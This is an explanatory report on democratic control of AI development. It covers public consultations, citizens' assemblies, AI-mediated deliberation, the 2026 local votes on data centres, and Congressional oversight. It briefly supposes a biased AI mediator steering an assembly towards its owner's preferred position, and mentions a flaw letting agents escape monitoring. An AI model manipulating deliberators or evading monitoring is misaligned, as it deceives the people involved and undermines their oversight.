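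As of early December, Congress had passed none of these bills, and any still unfinished will expire in January. The new Democratic majorities will probably favour a version that allows stricter state laws, but Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and could veto such a bill. Meanwhile, the state laws remain in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January.

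## Elections, legislatures and citizens' assemblies in decisions about AI

An auditor can check whether a company made a model as safe as it promised, but whether anyone should build the model at all is a political question. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) consider this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median human. They think the public should decide whether to build AGI, because it would change everybody's life. Currently, a few people at a few companies are making that choice.

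### Public input and public control

Some AI companies already ask the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome this, but write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites input still chooses the questions and which decisions the answers affect.

Suppose a company asks 10,000 people whether its chatbot should give medical advice. They might agree on an excellent rule, and the company might follow it. But the company hasn't asked them whether it should build a model that could replace their doctors, and it could ignore them if they raised the subject.

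Lazar and Pascal expect investors to win whenever the public interest conflicts with profit, whatever a company's legal structure. They cite the events of November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

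Lazar and Pascal would want a public decision about AGI even if engineers could make it perfectly safe. If AGI governed better than people do, officials would be tempted to let it enforce the rules, then write them, and finally choose society's priorities. Research on automation suggests that people would supervise it badly, even if they kept the legal right to overrule it. Lazar and Pascal therefore want public oversight of private developers, as well as a publicly funded developer.

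Human cloning, their example of a technology that people chose not to pursue, is a weaker precedent than it looks. Many countries banned cloning a person, but the US Congress never did. There was also little money to be made from cloning, whereas companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

### Objections to letting the public decide

In a Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley also argues for putting AI to a vote, but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask". In a referendum on whether companies may build AGI, voters who would allow it only under strict inspection could not express that view. If voters chose a ban, a developer could also claim that its newest model fell just short of AGI. Legislatures handle such questions better because they can amend a proposal and return to it the following year.

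AI may also develop too fast for any vote to be held in time. This is a good reason for a legislature to give officials limited emergency powers in advance, rather than leave the decision to companies, which are under pressure to move quickly.

Others object that voters know too little about AI. Most people cannot judge whether a training run is dangerous, and they should listen to those who can. But deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act, is partly a political judgement, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

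The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. If Americans voted against AGI and China built it anyway, Americans would give up the benefits and still face the danger. Voters could account for this by supporting a halt only if China agreed to one, but no country's voters can decide alone whether AGI will exist.

National elections, legislatures and citizens' assemblies don't represent people in other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but an American decision to build AGI would affect everyone else too. Deliberation across borders is possible. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, but they could only advise Meta. A treaty would bind governments, but many of them were never fairly elected.

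| Channel | Who sets the question | Who takes part | Does the result bind? | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company consultation | The company | People the company or its partner recruits | No | Weeks or months |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually the government or legislature | People chosen by lot | Rarely, unless a legislature or referendum adopts it | A weekend to more than a year |
| Local ballot measure | Residents who collect signatures, or local officials | Local voters | Usually | Months |
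| National election and legislature | Parties and candidates, then committee chairs | Adult citizens, then their representatives | Yes, once a bill becomes law | Often years |

### Anthropic's consultation of 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike and identifies statements popular in every group, so a large faction cannot simply outvote a small one.

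Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Staff removed duplicate and irrelevant statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age and disability.

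The exercise had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. The company added a principle about disability to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in March 2024, but its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI, like Anthropic, chose which advice to take when it ran a similar exercise in 2025. It compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its model specification and changed some passages.

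The participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, but Anthropic did not ask them whether to build a more powerful one. A company that wanted to give up some control could let an outside body choose the questions, and could promise in advance to adopt the answers or publish its reasons for refusing. It could still withdraw that promise, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

### Citizens' assemblies

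The organisers of a citizens' assembly send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people, then select members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations.

A small, randomly chosen group can represent a country quite well. If 60% of citizens would support a pause in AI development after hearing the arguments, a random group of 100 would contain a majority for it about 97% of the time. If only 55% would support it, the figure falls to about 82%. These figures assume that everyone invited attends. In practice most people decline, and those who accept probably care more about politics than those who decline.

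Ireland has shown how a citizens' assembly can lead to a binding decision. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens and a judge who served as chair considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and recommended replacing it. Parliament debated their report and called a referendum for May 2018, in which 66.4% of voters approved replacing the ban. The process took 18 months, and legislators could have stopped it at any point.

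Taiwan acted faster on a question about AI. Scammers were using fake videos of celebrities in online adverts, so in March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected 447 people to discuss the problem online. In July, the legislature passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for adverts. But the government already wanted to act and hardly anyone defends scammers, so this was a much easier decision than halting a profitable industry.

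The government usually chooses the question for a citizens' assembly, which lets it avoid awkward ones. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, however, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked the subjects since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A national council of this kind could put AGI on the agenda even if no party wanted to discuss it.

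### AI as a mediator

AI could make deliberation cheaper by doing some of the work of a human chair. In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It used two language models:

1. Each member of a small group wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
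2. One model drafted several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest support.
4. Members criticised this draft, and the system used their criticisms to write new ones.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a member of each group wrote a competing statement, and participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly as if four people in an evenly divided group of 100 had changed sides. The system also worked in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

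These gains are modest, and the human writers were ordinary participants, so a professional mediator might have done better than the machine. The machine also did not check facts, so five people who shared a false belief could have ended up with a well-written statement of it.

A 2025 project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI on a larger scale. Over about a month, 7,890 people cast more than a million votes on almost 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google software helped summarise them. At least 80% of voters agreed on 2,370 of the ideas. But participants volunteered, whereas an assembly draws its members by lot, and they could support both better roads and lower taxes without having to choose between them.

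An AI mediator would also have some power over the outcome. Since AI can out-argue expert humans, a slightly biased mediator might lead an assembly towards its owner's preferred position while every member felt heard. Organisers could use models from two competing developers, publish the models' instructions, and let members see all the drafts. If the question is whether to restrict AI companies, they would be wise to use human mediators.

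### What Americans voted on in November 2026

In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). The share was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

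Voters also decided directly on data centres, through 41 local measures in ten American states on 3 November. They favoured limiting data centres in 40 of them, according to a tally by Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some, such as the largest | 12 |
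| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Required zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Passed a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Other published counts differ. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gave an early count of at least 33 places that had voted to keep data centres out. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 restrictive measures. Hickok and Rotenberg use a figure of 46 out of 47, which adds six votes from earlier in the year. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) wrongly describes every result outside Harwood as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. Only five measures were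 full bans, and nine of the 41 were non-binding.

Still, these votes come closer to public control than any company consultation. Mother Jones reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens rather than elected officials. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the right to approve or reject very large developments, including any that would draw over 20 megawatts. But state law often protects projects that already have permission, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

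### Electricity bills and advanced AI

None of the 41 measures addressed whether anyone should build AGI. National Law Review lists the main concerns as electricity demand, the size of the buildings, local incentives and whether residents had a say. The most common limit was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts. In Ohio, which had nearly half the measures, a local researcher told FOX 2 Detroit that worries about household electricity bills were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

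A town can ban a data centre but has no say over what the company trains elsewhere. If hundreds of towns did the same, AI might develop more slowly, but existing data centres would become more valuable. National Law Review predicts that their owners would face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Local bans could therefore strengthen the companies that already have the most computing power, which is probably not what most people who voted for the bans wanted.

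The NBC question is also ambiguous because it combined AI with data centres. Someone angry about a $40 increase in her electricity bill and someone afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. Pollsters could separate these concerns by asking half of their sample about data centres and the other half about advanced AI, or by asking opponents of a data centre whether they would accept it if the company paid for all its electricity.

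The evidence of unease about AI itself is better. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. But people can be concerned about their jobs, privacy or children, so these figures do not measure support for a ban.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning had records it rated strongly pro-AI. This would mean more if we knew how many Republicans with similar records kept equally competitive seats. Republicans generally support data centres more than Democrats do, and Republicans did badly everywhere.

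### The new majorities and the argument over a committee

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Trump, who says he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence, remains president until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

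Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI. Elections let people remove a government, but they are a crude way to instruct the next one. A voter who wanted cheaper electricity and one who wanted a ban on superintelligence may both have chosen the same candidate, who can then claim support for either.

Democrats have not agreed on who in Congress should oversee AI. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to consider a select committee on AI with its own resources. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. The other, Chuck Schumer, won the leadership vote on 1 December and has not said which kind of committee he favours.

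WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it "makes no sense" to take AI away from existing committees. Some Democrats also have an interest in keeping it there. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

They have a self-interested motive, but giving one committee too much control is a real danger. From 1946 to 1977, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nearly all nuclear legislation. Its members became experts, but also strong promoters of the industry they oversaw, and Congress eventually abolished it. An AI committee would likewise give lobbyists a small group of people to win over. Van Hollen's version seems safer because it would investigate while existing committees kept the power to write laws.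 But a bill could still stall while three of those committees argued over it.

### Industry money in elections

AI companies and their investors can try to elect legislators who will not regulate them. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in pledges. The industry is divided, though. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

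Mother Jones puts Elon Musk's spending on the 2026 midterms at $474 million, which it calls the largest amount any individual has given in one election cycle. His total for 2024 was more than $290 million, according to official filings. Reports to the Federal Election Commission covering the last weeks of the 2026 campaign were not due until 3 December, so totals published in November are provisional. Mother Jones also repeats a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners on data centres by about 100 to 1. This claim is harder to check because the campaigns report to many different state and local offices.

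Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate campaigns in Ohio suggest that industry money may work best on subjects voters are not thinking about. Federal filings show that funds backed by the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against him in 2024, and he lost. Andreessen Horowitz was among their biggest donors. In 2026, Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by 50% to 45.1%, FOX 2 Detroit reports. But 2026 was a far better year for Democrats, so the two elections cannot prove that voters' attention to the subject made the difference.

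Money can also influence a legislator without changing any votes in an election. A senator who has seen a colleague face $40 million of hostile adverts may quietly drop an amendment.

Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that more than 50 groups want Democratic leaders to give committee chairs only to members who refuse money from the industry's political funds. Such a rule would be less effective than it sounds, because these funds mostly buy their own adverts, which a candidate can condemn but cannot return. Since 2010, the Supreme Court has held that the government may not limit this independent spending. Public funding is more practical. New York City adds $8 for every $1 that a resident gives to a local candidate, up to $250 per donor. This helps candidates compete without large donors, though it cannot equal the spending power of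 a fund with $100 million.

### Legislators without engineers

Suppose a company tells a Senate committee that a proposed test would delay its next model by six months and find nothing useful. The senators need someone who can say whether this is true. If nobody on their staff has trained a large model, they will have to ask another AI company or a researcher who depends on one for funding.

Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The office produced some 750 studies on subjects such as nuclear war and genetic testing. Its board had equal numbers of members from each party, which made its work harder to dismiss as partisan. Congress could revive it for a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. Low pay would make it hard to recruit engineers, but some might accept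 a lower salary for two years. Rules would have to stop them from working on matters that affected their former employers.

House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November and want it to respond quickly when AI systems fail. Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. Those contacts will know a lot, but Congress should not have to rely on people in the industry to explain an accident at an AI company.

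### Hearings behind closed doors

In 2023, Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" closed to the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate never published a full record. They argue that this secrecy helped kill several bills, because voters did not know enough to demand them.

The secrecy was a mistake, but it probably explains less than Hickok and Rotenberg think. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Congress also held public hearings. At one in May 2023, Altman told senators on live television that AI needed regulation, but no law followed.

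Hickok and Rotenberg want early public hearings with workers, teachers, parents and independent scientists, and a timetable for legislation. The timetable may be more useful than the hearings, because voters can see when a leader misses a deadline. Some evidence has to stay secret for a while. If a company tells a committee about a flaw that lets agents escape monitoring, the committee should hear the details in private and publish the transcript once the company has fixed the flaw.

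Senior House Democrats have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The companies can decline for now, but in January the same Democrats will take over the committees and gain subpoena power.
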